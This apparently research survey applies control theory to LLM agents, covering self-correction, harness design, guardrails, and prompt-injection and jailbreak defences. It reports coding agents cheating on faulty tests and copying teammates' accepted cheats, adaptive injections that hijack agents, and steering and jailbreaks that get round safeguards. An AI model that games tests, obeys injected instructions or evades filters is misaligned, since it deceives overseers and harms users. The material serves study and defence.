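There is a reasonable case that stability proofs can apply to an assistant that handles email, because the mathematics does not require a continuously adjustable quantity. Doll and Shames verified a version of Lyapunov's theorem that covers both continuous systems and those that move in separate steps, and that allows the goal to be a set of states instead of a single point. One could therefore treat the conversation, the mailbox and the sent mail together as the state, and define the goal as the set of states in which the manager has an accurate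 summary and nobody else has received anything. Soatto and colleagues also suggested working with meanings instead of exact wording, and noted that feeding complete sentences back into a model raises questions of stability in the space of meanings.

Besides a definition of the state, a proof of stability needs a measure of distance in which a small distance means that the result is nearly right. Counting changed words does not work, because a summary that gives the wrong month for a deadline differs from the correct one by a single word, while a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with it. The token sequence also grows with every cycle, as Bhargava and colleagues note, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Nothing limits the disturbance's effect either, since one sentence in an email can change what the assistant does next.

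Some researchers avoid these problems by tracking a score. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) studies a program that learns how to set up the input of a fixed language model, choosing among 729 combinations of options such as prompt style, memory and checking steps. Paul argues that the kind of proof Prinos and colleagues achieved is not available here. Their language model is the controller and follows the rules of a catalogue, whereas Paul's is the plant and behaves randomly. Paul therefore uses a weaker definition from Zhang and colleagues' paper on harnesses, under which a system is stable if, apart from noise, its average reward does not fall as it gains experience.

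Paul then tested whether the system was stable in this sense. In three of four runs of 60 tasks each, the reward drifted slightly downwards. Paul plausibly attributes this to the small number of tasks compared with the 729 combinations, but the test did not confirm the prediction. The definition is also weak as a guarantee, because an assistant that fails at every task has a constant reward of zero and therefore counts as stable.

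The difficulty grows with several agents. Control theorists can prove that machines exchanging numbers will agree on a common value, and how fast. Du and Chan ask what agreement would mean when the agents exchange sentences, and they know of no worked-out answer.

The sceptics seem to be right about one-off tasks like the summary, but not about everything an assistant does. Stability is a sensible aim for a quantity that people care about and that can recover after a setback, such as the number of unanswered emails in a support team's mailbox. Another example is the number of errors in a draft that a model repeatedly corrects, and experiments can measure whether that number falls.

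A leak is different because no later action can unsend an email. A Lyapunov function that counted emails sent to the wrong people would have to fall back to zero after a leak, but that count cannot decrease. The suitable tool is a barrier function, for example one that equals 1 as long as every email has gone to a permitted address and −1 once any email has gone elsewhere. The filter that keeps this function positive is the same as the monitor's recipient check, and deriving it from control theory does not make it any stronger.

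## Experiments on feedback loops and scaffolding

The simplest feedback loop prompts a language model to check its own answer and try again. It needs no extra tools or data. Since 2023, researchers have measured whether this makes answers more reliable, and the results depend heavily on the model, the task and the source of the feedback.

### Models that check their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then use the review to answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that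 set often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

Some earlier studies that reported large gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and with that help GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested having several copies of a model debate the answer. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The extra computation helped, but having the models criticize each other gave no benefit beyond voting.

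These models are now old, and the title of the 2023 paper no longer holds as a general statement. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models and found that a second pass improved the pooled results on every benchmark they used. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for a set of true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked by substituting the values. Mistral Large's score on them rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. The second pass turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of the questions in benchmarks whose answers are harder to check.

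Other results are less favourable. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of self-correction methods, shows gains on complex reasoning, but models that already reason at length improved little and took much longer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covers 29 models with public weights. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. An operator therefore needs a way to predict whether another round of revision will help.

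### The threshold for another round

In April 2026, Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derived a rule from a simple model of the loop. In the terms of control theory, the language model is both the controller and the plant. Each answer is in one of two states, correct or incorrect, and a round of revision moves answers between them at two rates:

- the error correction rate *c*, the share of wrong answers that become right;
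- the error introduction rate *e*, the share of right answers that become wrong.

Let *a* be the accuracy before the round. Of the right answers, a share 1 − *e* stay right, and of the wrong answers, a share *c* become right. The new accuracy is therefore

*a′* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − *a*)*c* − *ae*. This is positive when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ae*, and dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*e* gives the rule:

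*c*/*e* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When a model is 80% accurate, revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than four times the rate of new errors (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Suppose the model has answered 80 of 100 questions correctly. If revision spoils 5% of the right answers, it loses 4, so it must correct more than 4 of the 20 wrong ones, or more than 20%.

The requirement rises steeply for better models. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule and calculates that the multiple is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a model that repairs every wrong answer loses accuracy if it spoils more than one in 19 of the right ones. Reitich also applies the method to the 2023 results for GPT-4, which started with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended the first round with 183. The published totals do not show how many of the nine wrong answers the model repaired, so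 it could have spoiled between 8 and 17 of the right ones.

Zhang published full counts for some models, which makes it possible to apply the rule to them.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*e*) | *c*/*e* | Needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
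| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with so many more right answers.

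The rule is exact arithmetic for any set of questions on which both rates have been measured, but it is less reliable for predicting results on new questions. Reitich estimated the rates on generated arithmetic problems and predicted accuracy on fresh ones, with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty stayed the same. When the new problems were all of one difficulty level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

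Liu and Meng measured the rates on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and made no difference for o4-mini. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. All the models that did not lose accuracy introduced errors at a rate below 0.5%. This 0.5% threshold is an observation about the models and questions tested, and does not follow from the rule.

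Liu and Meng then deliberately changed the rate of new errors. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut this rate from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can account for a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison between models because only the prompt changed. It also shows the limits of prompting, since removing new errors stopped the loss but produced almost no improvement. Liu and Meng suggest that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

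Prompts can also make answers worse. Zhang compared five ways of asking for a revision, using 11 models and the same initial answers. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral request did the least harm, while wording that pressed the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

### Repeated rounds and selective revision

Agents often revise more than once, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models how accuracy changes over many rounds. If *c* and *e* stay constant, setting *a′* equal to *a* in the formula above shows that accuracy settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*). With a correction rate of 20% and an error rate of 5%, it settles at 80% regardless of where it starts. After one round, a model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and one that starts at 95% falls to 91.25%,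 and both continue toward 80% in later rounds. The loop is stable in the control-theory sense in both cases, but it leaves the second model less accurate than it was at the start.

The rates probably change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse over successive rounds at recognising the correct answers that remain in the loop. This may be partly a selection effect, because correct answers that the model recognises leave the loop early. In those experiments, self-correction still fixed more answers than it spoiled.

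The control layer can also decide case by case whether to ask for a revision. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. On the questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with its gate the accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that the gates were tuned without the test questions.

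### Checks from outside the model

A test suite, a calculator or a database query gives the loop information that the model did not have. When a model reviews its own reasoning, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the mistake look right, but a test result does not depend on what the model believes. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that self-correction works well with reliable outside feedback. It found no earlier work that showed self-correction succeeding on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone.

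The threshold rule explains the difference. Suppose the control layer runs the tests after each attempt and stops as soon as a program passes. It never sends a passing program back for revision, so *e* is zero as far as the tests can measure, and any correction rate above zero improves the result. This is also why GPT-4 improved in 2023 when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop.

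Reitich measured what happens without such a stopping rule. When asked to revise 357 programs it had written that already passed their tests, Llama 3.2 broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the request also included material about the task from another model. Ordinary code that reran the tests and kept the earlier version when a revision failed would have prevented all of these losses.

However, an outside check cannot make a model able to fix its mistakes. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, examines how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired their own programs after running them against tests. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. A model was 36 times more likely to fix a failed program if another of its first attempts at the same task had already passed. In 38% to 49% of the cases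 it never fixed, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not raise the share of failed programs it fixed, and on the hardest benchmark it lowered that share by 7.5 points. Limiting repair to two or three attempts would probably keep most of the benefit and use much less compute.

The email assistant has few checks of this kind. Code can confirm that a summary mentions every email in the search results, or that each date in the summary appears in one of those emails. No test suite can confirm that the summary is fair, so the loop has to rely on a model or a person to judge that.

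### Changing the control layer while keeping the model

Self-checking is only one part of a control layer. Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in their paper on disclosing the harness, the source of the earlier comparison of one Claude model in two harnesses. They tested three models with similar scores on a public ranking, each with three control layers. The minimal version had no retries or checks. The improved version shortened the model's context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full version also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to any of the last ten states. Each of the nine combinations attempted the same 100 software tasks twice, with a limit of 50 steps.

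| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the control layer moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model under the same control layer moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0. The control layer accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did. The best model was different for each control layer.

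The improvement from minimal to full is consistent across all three models and large enough to take seriously. The ratio of 7.8 is less informative because it depends on the researchers' choice of nearly equal models and control layers that ranged from bare to elaborate. A weaker fourth model would have reduced the ratio. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability and do not claim that the ratio is universal. Some changes in ranking are also fragile. In the middle column, Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

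Public results show the same pattern, but with less control over other differences. On a smaller set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points. More software around the model is not always better. The company Vercel reported that an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

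Zhang and colleagues argue that reliability over long tasks is a property of the control layer, not of the model. They reason that the model receives only the input the control layer gives it, has earlier information only if the control layer puts it back, and cannot retry unless the control layer calls it again. They divide reliability into three quantities. Stability means that the expected distance from the goal does not grow. Context drift is the rate at which relevant information disappears from the model's input. Control lag is the number of steps from when a fault is detected to when a correction arrives.

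That description of the agent loop is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The distance from the goal after a step depends on which action the model chose, so stability in this sense depends on both the model and the controller. Control lag supports the claim better, although a prompt correction helps only if the model responds well to it. The experiment did not settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues proposed measures of the three quantities but did not apply them to their nine combinations. Their scores also suggest that an upgrade's effect depends on the model, since the same upgrade raised one model's score by 13.0 points and the others' scores by 8.5. Liu and Meng's results are even harder to reconcile with the claim, because self-correction helped some models and harmed others.

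The control layer alone can guarantee a property when it limits what can happen regardless of what the model outputs, as a recipient check does. How often the agent finishes a long task depends on both the model and the control layer, so tests of a model in one control layer do not show how reliable it will be in another.

### Steering back to safety instead of refusing

Most guards and monitors respond to danger by blocking an action. This is usually safe for an email assistant, because an unsent email rarely harms anyone. But a car speeding toward an obstacle needs a different action to take. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail that supplies one, based on the safety filters used in control engineering.

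The method starts with a margin, a number that measures how far the system is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If the best possible steering would clear every obstacle by half a metre, the value is 0.5. If every course ends in a crash, the value is negative, even before the car hits anything. The guardrail estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. It lets the action through if the value is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

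Nobody can calculate these values exactly for an agent that reads text, so the researchers trained a small language model to estimate them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns from the outcomes. The guardrail does not need access to the weights of the agent it protects, so one guardrail can serve several agents.

In the main test, the guardrail steered a simulated car around obstacles using only a written description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%. A controller with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2%, so the trained guardrail came fairly close to what was possible.

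In another experiment, other models drove and the guardrail stepped in only when it predicted failure. It gave the highest success rate with all three models tested. The comparison was with a version of Llama Guard retrained for driving, a filter that can only stop the agent. That filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car, and it did not help the cars reach the goal. Adding a separate recovery strategy made little difference, because the filter had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

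The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. An agent had to bring each cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without training, while the guardrail's own model succeeded with five before training. A difference of two carts is weak evidence. Code at the checkout could enforce the budget without error by refusing any payment over $50, but the user might then be unable to buy anything.

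In a third test, the guardrail advised another language model that simulated a human driver. When the guardrail stepped in only at dangerous moments, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a simulated driver that responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. In these runs the researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so the test measured how well its advice persuaded the driver.

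The safety certificate relies on values that a trained model estimates. If those values were exact, a positive one would prove that a safe course exists, much as a barrier function does. But the estimates were too optimistic, and the model correctly flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own recovery strategy would fail. The evidence for the guardrail is therefore statistical and comes from simulated cars and carts, with no attacker present. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail is trained for one fixed definition of failure.

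### Controllers inside the model

Some researchers apply feedback to a model's activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. Activation steering adds a suitable set of numbers at each layer, which can make the output less toxic or more truthful. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common steering methods act as proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the present error. Such controllers leave a lasting error when a constant disturbance acts on the system. Nguyen and colleagues build a PID controller by adding a term for the accumulated error, which removes that lasting error, and a term for the error's rate of change, which reduces overshoot. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (ICML 2026) treats each layer as approximately linear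 near its current activations. It can then use the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the remaining error against the size of the correction.

The theoretical guarantees in both papers cover activations, not text. Nguyen and colleagues analyse the average difference between two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, so an individual prompt can still be far from the target. The guarantee in the ICML paper bounds how far activations stray from a chosen setpoint. Neither result proves that a model whose activations are near the target will never write a forbidden sentence, and only experiments can test how activations near the target affect the text. The methods require access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model through an online service does not have. An operator can also use them to weaken a model's safeguards. In one test, Nguyen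 and colleagues used steering to make models answer harmful requests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Feedback can also spread faults from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of coding agents, with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to treat the tests specially and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the faulty test's expected answer.

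Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

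In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In effect, this meant the control layer would reward cheating that the instructions prohibited. With the sentence included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

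Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalising the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a second model reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated too, which is much less than 94% but still well above the rate for agents working alone.

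Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. An accepted cheat signals that cheating is allowed, which would explain why the label matters so much and why one sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. A cheat also shows agents a working way to pass a test that every honest program fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite order, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one setting does not establish which company's models are safer. The results do show that the same control layer can lead to cheating in most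 runs with one model and none with another.

To test how far a single fault could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Cheating did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. It lasted longest within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

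After an honest teammate's warning, agents were also more likely to cheat if the software had already accepted the cheat (82%) than if the cheat had no label (20%).

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures do not show how often such outbreaks occur in practice. The experiments do reveal a weakness in outside checks. A loop that keeps whatever passes the tests will keep cheats when a test is faulty, and in a team the control layer can then make an accepted cheat an example for every agent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, and letting warnings reach the team before the software accepts anything. Vaid leaves another option, deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, for future research.

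## Experiments on filters and model training against prompt injection

Almost none of the experiments on feedback loops involved an attacker. An outside attacker who writes to the email assistant wants it to fail and can try as often as they like. The impossibility proofs about filters don't give error rates, so researchers have to measure how often these attacks succeed. Most of the defences they test are probabilistic, meaning they make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out.

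### The AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker tries to hijack it. Many later experiments use these simulations.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
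| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each test case pairs a user task with an attack goal from the same workplace. For example, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

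After the agent finishes, ordinary code scores it by inspecting the workplace, checking, for instance, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that deceives the agent might also deceive the judge. They report three scores: task completion rate without an attack, task completion rate under attack, and attack success rate. A task completed under attack counts only if the agent did nothing harmful.

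The models tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because a weaker model could follow an injected instruction but fail to complete the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect either resistance or incompetence, and the task completion rate helps to tell which.

### Marking, detecting and training

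The usual probabilistic defences act at different points in the agent loop (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*).

Some defences mark untrusted text before the model reads it. The control layer can put special delimiters around each tool result and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Spotlighting transforms the text to show where it came from. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. These methods add little overhead, but they depend on the model to respect them. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style influences a model more than its label does, which suggests that models often won't follow the marks.

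Other defences use a separate detection model, usually a classifier trained on examples of injections and ordinary text, to score each tool result. If the score exceeds a threshold, the control layer discards the result or stops the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also discards more harmless results. Some detectors check the agent's behaviour instead. One method gives the model a secret to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Another runs a second copy of the agent in parallel and checks for unexpected differences between the two.

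Developers can also train the main model to ignore embedded instructions. StruQ trains a model on inputs that contain injections, with the answer to the user's request as the target. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection. Other methods apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks. A simple reward is *u* × (1 − *a*), where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it completes the attacker's, so the reward is 1 only if the agent completes the user's task and not the attacker's.

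*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. PIPETTE is also the name of the team's own training method. The tests used five fixed attacks with 420 AgentDojo cases each. In the results, a task counts as completed under attack even if the attacker also succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
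|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting (marking) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching (marking) | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (detection) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detection) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely, but another succeeded in 31% of cases. With either detector, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence, because the detectors discard the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. An outsider who only wants to stop the email assistant from working could exploit this.

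### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All five attacks in that comparison were static. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 such attacks no longer worked on the newest models.

In a June 2026 study, He and colleagues tested marking, detection and training against static attacks and six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had looked strong in the static tests, including PIGuard and a trained model called Meta-SecAlign.

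Adaptation probably does not account for the whole 20-point gap. The static rates come from 420 cases, whereas the adaptive rates come from 40 cases that the researchers selected as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. The static attacks would presumably also have succeeded more often on those 40 cases. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 points.

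Other studies support the conclusion that static tests are too optimistic. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers to defeat twelve published defences, most of which had been introduced in papers reporting attack success rates near zero. Kurakin and colleagues still found successful injections against the strongest models they tested in November 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon. Their attackers hijacked that model in 34 of 100 scenarios with Google's separate filters switched off.

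### Attacks through images

A fairer comparison of static and adaptive attacks comes from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested two kinds of web browser agent based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. Both kinds look at screenshots, so an injection can reach them through the image of a page. One kind also received a list of the page's buttons and links, while the other received only the screenshot. The planted content looked harmless, and nothing in the screenshot revealed where it led.

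With no defence, static attacks succeeded in 89% of runs with the first kind of agent and 92% with the second. The researchers then adapted the attacks to each defence, using 11 defence set-ups for the first kind and 10 for the second. On average, the adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs with each kind of agent, roughly as often as static attacks did with no defence. The researchers do not report adaptive attacks on undefended agents, which might have succeeded even more often.

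The static and adaptive attacks started from the same 180 pages, so the selection of cases cannot explain the difference between them. With the detector SnapGuard in place, static attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the first kind of agent and 24% against the second. Adaptive attacks succeeded 81% and 78% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the image's visual complexity. It had apparently been reacting to the plain look of the test pages rather than to the attack, which would explain why changing their appearance was enough to defeat it.

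Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages, after which it stopped every static attack. However, when they replaced the hostile content with ordinary notices, the detector raised false alarms on 39% of pages for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. They do not report how the retrained detector performed against new adaptive attacks. A detector that receives only the screenshot has little basis for distinguishing hostile notices from ordinary ones that look alike. Code that checks a link's address before the agent follows it would have more information, but someone would have to decide which addresses to allow.

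### Repetitive training attacks

Developers need a supply of injections to train an agent against, and they often generate these automatically. A program writes injections and tries them on the agent, and the developers then train the agent to resist the ones that worked. The PIPETTE study (He et al.) found that the program with the most successful injections is not always the best one to use for training.

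The researchers compared two published attack programs on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three attacks not used in training. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates its own answers to clean inputs. They also tested collections from PIPETTE. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks, measured on 40 cases.

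| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a program finds a technique that works, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both programs have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so an old technique in new words can pass as a new attack. PIPETTE instead gives extra reward for a successful attack whose technique differs from those already found.

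The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is weak, because the difference is 8 of 40 cases in the first row but only one or two in the other three. The cases were also difficult. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent, since its attacks gave the strongest defence in every row. However, its collections were also the largest for both models, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

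Training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15% after imitation learning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 30% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. A likely reason is that the simple reward is zero both when an agent obeys an attacker and when it gives up halfway, so it doesn't indicate which mistake to correct.

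PIPETTE's training method teaches the model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores each token the model writes, giving a higher score if the token would have been more likely after a hint to ignore the injection than after a hint to obey it. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

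PIPETTE also did better than earlier training methods under adaptive attack. On the 40 cases, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 70% of the time against the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, 30% after the earlier method SecOPD, and 5% after PIPETTE. Against GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time before PIPETTE and 10% after. The attacking program relied on small models and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

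### Classifier filters for harmful content

Some of the most detailed figures on filters come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which defend against users who try to jailbreak a model to get information about, for example, chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They used these examples to train one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

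The researchers tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to search for a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on all ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. They estimated that participants spent over 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. However, this version was impractical to use because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

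The second version was practical. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than the model did without classifiers, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, but those attempts were generated automatically. The people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version never attacked this one.

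Because of a bug in the surrounding software, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The software kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the reply. Even a classifier that is always right offers little protection if the control layer stops the output too late.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges the reply together with the prompt, because attackers had found ways to hide a forbidden request or disguise the reply so that neither looked harmful by itself. To save compute, later versions screen every conversation with a lightweight check and run the large classifier only on suspicious ones. In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues' theorem about low-compute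 filters does not cover such a system, because the theorem assumes a filter without access to the model's internals.

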